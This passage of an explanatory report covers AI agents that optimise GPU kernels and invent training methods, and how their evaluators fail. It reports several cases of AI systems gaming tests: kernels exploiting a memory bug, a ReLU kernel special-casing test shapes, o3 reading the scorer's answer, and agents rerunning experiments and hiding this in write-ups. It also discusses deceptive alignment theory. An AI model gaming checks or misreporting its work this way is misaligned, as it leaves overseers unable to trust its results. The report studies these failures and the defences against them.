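The factor of 17 is a maximum, and the baseline was general-purpose code, which is easier to beat than the expert rule in the Gemini case. Besides speeding up models, KernelEvolve can supply missing kernels. Meta has more than 1,500 models for ranking advertisements, and a single missing kernel can force it to do part of a model's work on separate servers. In one example, this raised the delay for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. KernelEvolve takes hours to write and optimise a kernel for a new kind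 of chip, while experts take two to eight weeks.

Meta's own chips are absent from the data that language models train on, so the team gave KernelEvolve a library of facts about the hardware to consult. Leaving knowledge out of an AI's training data might therefore not be enough to limit it, because a capable model could write code for a chip it had never learned about once someone gave it access to the documentation.

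These speedups do not directly help the system that found them, because the kernels serve models that rank advertisements rather than write code.

### Moving Claude to AMD chips

*Anthropic’s IPO roadshow video* (Willison, 2026) transcribes parts of a November 2026 video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. In the video, co-founder Tom Brown recalls that adding a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months. When Anthropic started using AMD chips in 2026, it gave the work to Mythos, one of its strongest models. Mythos got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help, and ported or wrote nearly all of the kernels.

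The work the model finished in three days covered only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, for a single model, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. The earlier work it was compared with had taken up to 12 months. 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that it was an internal model and that the port reached a usable level of performance, though not necessarily as fast as on other chips.

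Brown had told what seems to be the same story in July. In that version, reported in Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*, one engineer connected Claude to a rack of AMD chips, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. Measured performance kept rising while the engineer was away. SemiAnalysis' *Can AMD Break the CUDA Moat?* specifies that the work was on software for running Claude, not training it, and notes that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. That probably made the job easier than on a closed platform.

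The baseline is also imprecise, because Anthropic compared the AMD work with its earlier experience of other chips, when it had less software to build on. The company also had an obvious interest in impressing investors. Even so, a generous comparison alone cannot explain a drop from months to days. The port's main effect is to increase the supply of chips on which Anthropic can easily run Claude. It does not reduce the computation that Claude needs.

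### Cheaper training and different learning

All of the kernel, compiler and chip results above leave the learning algorithm alone. It helps to split the training time into two factors:

$$\text{training time} = \text{number of steps} \times \text{time per step}$$

A faster kernel reduces only the time per step, so the finished model is the same but takes less time to train. A better optimizer can reduce the number of steps. A change to the network itself can affect the time per step, the number of steps, and how good the model eventually gets.

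*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, describes a test in which two coding agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, tried to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. They could change the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and some other settings. Only the number of steps counted, so faster code would not have improved their score. The best human result was 2,990 steps, and Claude reduced this to 2,930, a saving of 2%. The agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, so the search could save compute overall only if the improvement carried over to much larger models.

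Recursive has published results of both kinds. The company's founders include former research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it aims to build AI that improves itself, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the company's own measurements on three public tests. For each test, an automated system proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to decide what to try next.

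| Test | Goal | Best result before | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Lowest error on unseen text after five minutes of training on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Shortest time to train a small model to a set loss on eight GPUs | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Fastest versions of 235 GPU kernels | Score of 0.699 | Score of 0.754 |

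Only the kernel test is purely about making computation more efficient. On its scale, 0.5 represents optimised PyTorch code and 1.0 represents an estimate of the most the hardware could do. Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap, but the score doesn't translate directly into a percentage of time saved.

The speedrun rewards any change that saves time, whether by reducing the number of steps or making each one faster. Recursive's gain was under 3%, on a test where people had already set 83 records. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (Socher, 2026), a talk by one of the people behind the system, came before the official timing for the speedrun's leaderboard.

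In the NanoChat test, the system changed the model itself. One of the largest gains came from tables that store learned information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and feed it into the attention layers. These tables give the model a memory for short phrases that takes little compute, so it can learn them more efficiently than the previous design did. The earlier best result came from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive first removed some minor tricks that had made that result look better than it was, then tested it with ten random seeds. Recursive's own model needed about 1.3 times less training to reach the quality of an earlier published run.

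Recursive repeated the search from a plain, untuned model. The model improved from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, which also slightly beat the public project. The company acknowledges that the language models behind its system may already have known many of the published techniques. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the system can combine known techniques into a good training method than that it can invent one.

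Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models while also improving the model's quality. This case is harder to classify because faster kernels alone would not have improved the quality. Either the search changed the model or its training method, or Klarna used some of the time it saved to train for longer. Google, which sells AlphaEvolve as a service, gave no starting speed, measure of quality or description of the changes.

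The same announcement describes a customer, Schrödinger, whose needs resemble those of the restricted AI. Schrödinger makes software for chemistry and materials science, and it used AlphaEvolve to make both the training and the running of machine-learned force fields, which simulate atoms, about four times faster. Google again did not publish the baseline or say whether the faster models were as accurate as the old ones.

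Socher does not consider Recursive's results full recursive self-improvement, because the system improved small models separate from itself. He reserves the term for a system that can identify its own weaknesses and change its own training and surrounding software in its next version.

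## What the scoring of candidates can miss

All the searches described so far keep the candidates that score best, so the quality of the evaluator limits what they can find. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and sometimes it is wrong, so a candidate gets credit for something it does not do. The score can also be accurate but too narrow, because a candidate that does well on every test can have other properties that nobody tested.

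A flaw in the evaluator matters even if very few candidates exploit it, because a search tests so many. Suppose each candidate has a one in a thousand chance of exploiting the flaw. The chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which is about 10% for 100 candidates and over 99.9% for 10,000. The false score is often far higher than any honest one, and then the search keeps that candidate and builds on it.

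### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that appeared to make GPU code much faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated PyTorch operations into CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, and then evolved faster versions. The operations came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. The evaluator compared each CUDA kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both.

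According to the paper, 186 of the 250 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, and the median speedup among these was 1.52x. For some operations the speedup was 50x or more. Sakana also released over 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

The kernels were public, so other people tested them and could not reproduce the speedups. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user spotted the problem after examining some of the kernels. Within days Sakana published a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised and promised a revised paper.

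An exploit of this type can be simple. Suppose the evaluator runs PyTorch first, saves a copy of the correct answer, and releases the original's memory. When the kernel then requests memory for its own answer, it may get the same block, with the correct numbers still in it. A kernel that does nothing else would then pass the comparison and be extremely fast.

The revision appeared in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues). On 200 of the KernelBench tasks, an updated version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, but this fell to 1.49 times when the team excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the cheating kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Flawed tasks could therefore double the apparent speedup, although the new average is not a direct correction of the February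 median because the team used newer language models and fewer tasks.

The team also built a stricter benchmark that varies the initial values and the shapes of the inputs. The best kernels on this benchmark were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, which computes a network's output. Kernels for two simple operations lost their advantage on input shapes that the search had not used, but a kernel for a block of an image classifier kept it.

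### False speedups in newer systems

In July 2026 the company Weco announced AIDE², in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another agent that does machine learning research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested the agents for false speedups. The agents tried to make GPU kernels faster and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The team then put the kernels into the training code of three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained.

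The starting agent produced false speedups in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and network (about 21). After eight days of rewriting, the rate was 32% (about 12), compared with 39% (about 15) for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The rewritten agent therefore did better than the human-built one on only about three more combinations. Weco's first figures, which Noqta reported, were slightly higher but showed the same pattern.

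Srikanth and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Some may have had innocent causes. For example, a kernel can be fast when nothing else is using the chip's memory and lose that advantage when it runs alongside other kernels.

It is also unclear why the rate fell. The system chose between versions of the agent by their scores on hidden data from other kinds of task, which may have favoured agents that avoid shortcuts. The final agent also tells its language model that hidden tests will decide the score. The agent's rule against lucky outliers cannot explain the drop, because the rule never changed which solution the agent picked when the team replayed it on other test runs.

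Longer searches seem to make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the scores that agents could see with their results on hidden, more realistic tasks. In 73.8% of the kernel optimizations, the visible score improved but the results on the hidden tasks did not. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100. Having the agents criticise their own work lowered the rate on kernels by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it did not help consistently on programming problems.

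A speedup can also be misleading when nobody has cheated. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) points out that KernelBench's usual baseline runs PyTorch without TF32, a mode that makes matrix multiplication much faster but slightly less precise on recent NVIDIA GPUs. Programmers can switch it on with one line of code. A generated kernel that uses TF32 looks impressive against this baseline, but it may only match the speed engineers already get by switching the mode on.

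Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 for the baseline, added hidden correctness tests, and then evaluated kernels from seven language models that were current in May 2026. The measured average speed of kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. The baseline change alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected another 2.4%.

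One of the kernels that failed the hidden tests was for ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. All the standard test inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if it did, returned it unchanged. Its measured speedup was 374x.

Language models may still be able to write fast kernels despite this result. Each model had five independent tries per problem and no feedback. In another number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on problems that combine several operations.

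False scores do more lasting damage if developers also use them to train the language model that writes the candidates. *Kevin* (2025) describes early experiments in which small models often copied the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace. When a model can't yet write a correct kernel, copied answers are likely to be the only ones that earn a reward, so training reinforces the copying. A larger model copied less, but it still tended to rewrite the easy operations and leave the important ones in PyTorch. The team then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations.

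Evaluators outside kernel engineering have the same weakness. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. When the goal was to reduce hallucinations (invented statements), the agent sometimes bypassed the program that detected them instead of making its answers more accurate.

### What each defence catches

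Hidden tests work best when they differ from the visible ones in relevant ways. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 caught the most failures, including the ReLU kernel's. Hidden tests can also expose overfitting that involves no cheating. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on private tests from a programming contest and found that two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

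Hidden tests become less useful each time a search uses them to select candidates. AIDE² graded about a hundred versions of its agent on the same hidden tests, so some could have scored well by luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the chosen agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

Another defence is to have people or language models read the code. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts to speed up real software were reward hacks that the correctness tests missed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, report that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating in programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little. Language models are less reliable on subtle errors. Sakana's automated reviewers were 73% to 82% accurate on small sets of correct and incorrect kernels, which is good enough to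 filter candidates but not to approve one.

Reviewing the code can catch cheating that the tests miss. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both corrections. Both models flagged the same six, and people confirmed cheating in four. The team then removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated those kernels again, and the exploits no longer worked.

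Independent measurement catches faults in the evaluator. *Case Study* (2026), from the company Wafer, describes a kernel with an apparent 104x speedup that was reading meaningless data from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added one that tested whether its results were repeatable. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with several such safeguards. The scoring program runs where the agents cannot change it, one agent attacks any evaluator that another has written, and a third rechecks the final result without seeing the evaluator.

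Keeping candidates away from the evaluator matters because some will search it for the answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast kernel. Its code instead searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the program had already calculated, and returned that.

Physics provides another check. If a kernel needs $F$ arithmetic operations and must move $Q$ bytes, on a chip that can do at most $P$ operations and move at most $W$ bytes per second, its running time cannot be less than

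$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\; \frac{Q}{W}\right).$$

Applying ReLU to a billion four-byte numbers requires reading 4 GB and writing 4 GB. A chip that moves 4,000 GB per second needs at least 2 milliseconds for this, so a kernel that finishes in 0.01 milliseconds has not applied ReLU to all the numbers.

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which Recursive tested its kernels, measures speed against physical limits of this kind. It also runs each kernel in a separate process and scans its code for known tricks. While building the benchmark, Lin, Modi and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions as reward hacking. Comparing a result with the physical limit can reveal an impossibly large speedup, but a false speedup of 1.4 times could easily stay within the limit.

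The strongest defence is a formal equivalence check, which proves that a candidate gives the right answer for every possible input. The method that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications is correct if it satisfies 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. A computer can check them all exactly, so no incorrect method can pass.

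Kernels are harder to check for exact equivalence. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a good kernel may not be exactly equivalent to the original. Google relied on human experts instead to check AlphaEvolve's attention kernel. An equivalence check also doesn't verify the timing, so a kernel can be provably correct even if its measured speedup is false.

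A new learning algorithm usually can't be checked by proving that it is equivalent to an existing one. A better optimizer, for example, is supposed to produce different weights from the old one, and people can only find out whether those weights are good by testing the trained model.

### When the score is right but narrow

Tests can miss some of a model's behavior even when every score is correct. The learned optimizer from 2020 trained models well, but its designers needed a special experiment to discover that it also pulled weights toward zero. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the more serious possibility that a search returns a model that pursues its own objective.

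Hubinger and colleagues start from the fact that a search selects models by how they behave, regardless of what goes on inside them. On some tasks, the models that behave best may do their own searching, comparing possible actions and choosing the one that ranks highest by some internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer. ("Optimizer" here means anything that searches for the best option by some measure, a broader sense than elsewhere.) Nobody chose the internal objective, which survived because it led to good scores.

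Let $B(x,a)$ measure how well action $a$ serves the intended objective in situation $x$, and let $M(x,a)$ be the same for the model's internal objective. The model gets a perfect score if

$$\arg\max_a M(x,a) = \arg\max_a B(x,a) \quad \text{for every tested } x.$$

The two objectives can still conflict in situations that nobody tested, where the model may pursue the wrong one just as competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed a similar failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, often ignoring the coin.

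Hubinger and colleagues name several conditions that make a mesa-optimizer more likely:

- The tasks vary so much that searching for an answer works better than storing one for each case.
- The model is large enough, and flexible enough, to carry out a search.
- Training favours compact solutions, and a search procedure can be shorter than a long list of rules.
- The model has a memory, so it can keep track of a plan.

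In the worst case, the model behaves well in training to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three further conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, understand that it is being selected and for what, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Better scores would then be no reassurance, because such a model would behave well under testing too.

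### Objections and evidence

One objection is that neural networks may be collections of rules of thumb with no internal objective. In the coin experiment, a habit of moving right would explain the agent's behaviour. This would make strategic deception less likely, but the agent still went to the wrong place.

People sometimes argue that training will probably find a wrong objective, because the intended objective is only one of many that fit the training results. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data, since far more functions fit the training data than generalize well. But networks often do generalize. This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training finds the intended objective when a similar one would produce the same test results.

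There is now direct evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone building a planner into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They found representations of future moves inside the network and could change the agent's behavior by altering them. This strongly supports one step of the 2019 argument, though the network planned toward the goal its designers wanted.

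A flawed evaluator can cause problems well beyond false scores if a model that learns to exploit it also starts to misbehave in other ways. Experiments have found this in some cases but not others. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on a model that learned to cheat in some situations and sometimes found new ways to do it, but did not become misaligned more generally. The paper contrasts this with work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who trained a model in the company's real coding environments and found strong, consistent misalignment. They had also trained the model on synthetic documents, which may partly explain the difference.

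None of these experiments involved a search over learning algorithms that returned one with a hidden objective. Hubinger and colleagues' argument is still mostly theoretical for model-builders.

### From a band-gap predictor to a learning agent

The band-gap model from the chemistry example meets almost none of the conditions. It is a random forest, which has no memory of earlier compounds, takes no actions and compares no plans, so it could hardly have an objective of its own.

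The predictor's errors can still mislead the restricted AI. If the AI ranks a million hypothetical compounds by predicted band gap, the top of the list will contain disproportionately many whose gaps were predicted wrongly. The predictor is now the evaluator in a new search, and it has the same weakness as Sakana's. But here the AI's knowledge of chemistry is enough to address the problem, because it can have the top candidates checked by quantum-mechanical calculation or in a laboratory.

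The restricted AI might instead request an agent that plans experiments, learns from the results and works on many kinds of material. This agent would need memory and would have to handle situations its builder did not foresee, and comparing plans would help it do its job. Most of the conditions for a mesa-optimizer would then be met. Deceptive alignment would also require the agent to understand its own training, which is more likely if the builder starts from a large language model than if it trains a small network on laboratory data alone. Checking the training data would not be enough, because data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

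If the order is for a learning algorithm, any unwanted tendency in it could affect every model trained with it. A short formula like Lion's has little room to hide such a tendency compared with a rule stored in a neural network. The restricted AI could check whether the resulting models predict chemistry well, but without knowledge of machine learning, it would hardly know what else to test.

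## How well AI agents invent new training methods

As of late 2026, the most capable system available for building models is a general AI agent that does machine learning research. Recursive's automated researcher beat strong human results by combining known techniques, but inventing a new method seems much harder. In the most direct test so far, two leading models fell far short of a training method people had recently found. However, the companies that make such models report that AI is already speeding up their own research.

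### Rediscovering a method the models had not seen

Testing whether a model can invent a method is difficult because its training data may already describe that method. For its InnovationEval test, the research group Epoch AI avoided this problem by choosing a method that people had developed so recently that the models could not have seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test.

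The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It is a form of post-training, the further training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems gives each whole attempt a single score. If the model's program fails with an error message, SDPO also runs the model over the same attempt again with the message included in its input, which changes the probability the model gives to each token. Training then pushes the model toward those revised probabilities even when the message is absent. The model therefore learns which parts of an attempt were wrong as well as that the attempt failed.

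OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. They had no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the results. Epoch then compared their gains with SDPO's:

$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

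On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not usefully improve performance, and Owen (2026) puts its share at 2%.

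Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best scores. Repeating runs raises the best score by chance alone. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both models also described their new mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

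Owen and Bye do not know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, people had to check every result, and a restricted AI could not do that for a training method it had ordered.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a good idea work as well as coming up with one.

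The test covers only one method, and it compares the agents with a paper that people published because the method succeeded. Many human projects with the same budget would also have fallen short of SDPO. The results show that the agents could not match a successful project, which is harder than matching a typical researcher.

### Research projects graded by the original authors

Epoch's agents had a score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) instead tested agents on the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent worked on each question, and the researchers who had written the original paper graded the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. They prefer it to submitting AI-written papers to anonymous peer review, which they consider overstretched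 and partly random.

The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers. The team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports some surprisingly basic failures, such as ignoring explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get feedback from an AI reviewer, and how long the paper could be. The same failures appeared when the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different supporting software, so they were not unique to one system. However, two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge a different answer harshly.

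*AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026) contains ten research codebases for training models. An agent gets one codebase and four hours on a GPU, and must write a change that measurably improves the training algorithm. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and whether they could attempt the task at all depended mostly on how much reasoning they were allowed. Four hours leaves little time for failed attempts, so the benchmark tests quick improvements more than research.

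*ResearchGym* (February 2026) has agents go through the full cycle of proposing and testing hypotheses on tasks taken from published papers. In one run, an agent beat the solution from an ICML 2025 spotlight paper. Most runs went less well. The agents were impatient, managed their time and computing resources poorly, and put too much confidence in weak hypotheses. The study used models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so its failure rates are out of date, but the successful run shows that even those models could occasionally reach the level of a good paper.

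### Where the score is quick and exact

Agents do far better when a program can measure within minutes whether a change helped. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, extended the company's earlier test to 18 models and 153 runs. The test is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from an ordinary tuned optimizer that needed 3,290 steps, not from the best public results. By then the human record was 2,600 steps.

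To claim an improvement, an agent had to train the small model eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. This margin reduced the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand, and the fixed seeds prevented agents from trying different seeds until one gave a good result, a practice Epoch had seen.

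| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Almost all the models found similar ideas but differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When changing one setting at a time stopped improving results, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful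 together.

Many agents also studied the noise in their measurements. GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable, so two training runs with the same seed give slightly different losses. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of the instructions, and agents in 42 of about 100 runs discovered it. Because this noise is much smaller than the difference between seeds, an agent that knows about it can detect a small improvement by comparing two methods on one seed, without needing many training runs.

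No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or an effect of the task, which rewards small gains. The ranking is rough, because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. On Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. The 82% figure is therefore a result for one model in one setting, not a general measure of how close agents are to human researchers.

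The evaluator METR covers a wider range of work in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its main measure is the time horizon $h$, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

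The number $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR's better testers took the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could make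 the doubling time wrong as well.

METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

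### Why a score makes so much difference

The contrast is clearest for Fable 5, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record in the speedrun but achieved 2% of the human gain in Epoch's test. Computing power does not explain the difference, since the speedrun took 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, little more than half of what Epoch provided.

One likely cause is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can supply one when it can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Models have therefore had far more practice at solving checkable problems than at choosing research directions.

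The other cause is that fast scoring lets an agent make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas. Suppose one idea in twenty improves a method. An agent that can test fifty ideas has a 92% chance of finding at least one improvement, even if it can't tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. If it can test only three, the chance is 14%. Training a small model to a set loss is quick, while a post-training experiment presumably takes much longer, so Epoch's agents could test fewer ideas. An open research question may have no score at all, so the agent must decide for itself whether a finding matters.

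This also affects which orders a model-builder can fill. The band-gap order comes with data and an error measure, so it is the kind of work agents do well. An order for a generally better way to train neural networks is not that kind of work unless someone first turns it into a small, fast test that predicts results on large models, which the search for Lion showed is difficult.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

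AI companies can see how their models perform in real research, but they choose what to publish. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the development of new models, and that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. The Luna example is important because one model trained another, but an agent can do that with established methods. Token output measures how much researchers use the system, and usage may rise faster than the benefit they get from it.

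Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened but might come sooner than most institutions expect. It also said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage is hard to interpret because a minor choice between two experiments counts as much as the choice of what to research.

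The company also reported that its contributors were producing eight times as much code, but this is a poor measure of how fast research is advancing. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every result needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold increase would mean that people write much more code for each result.

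The Financial Times reported on 29 November 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had credited recursive self-improvement for the Gemini 4 releases, but full recursive self-improvement was described as still distant on Google's own podcast. Both statements can be true if Kavukcuoglu meant that existing models helped people build the new ones.

The strongest evidence of an overall speedup comes from an outside evaluation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably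 accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

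The estimate still matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it may soon meet the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

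A twofold speedup is consistent with the failures in Epoch's test, because research can go much faster when people choose the questions and agents do the engineering, even if no agent invents a method. The speedup is therefore poor evidence that a model-builder could do the same work on its own.

### A lasting limit or a closing gap

The weak results on open-ended research may reflect a lasting limit, or agents may be improving at it a year or two later than they did at coding. One reason to suspect a lasting limit is that Prime Intellect ran 18 models from many companies and none produced a fundamentally new method, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one company's training. Another is that making models larger will not by itself fix the shortage of good rewards for judgement.

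*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam finds that the trends overestimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Task lengths at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly. But uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could not explain a factor of 33, and slow growth in real work is to be expected if benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score.

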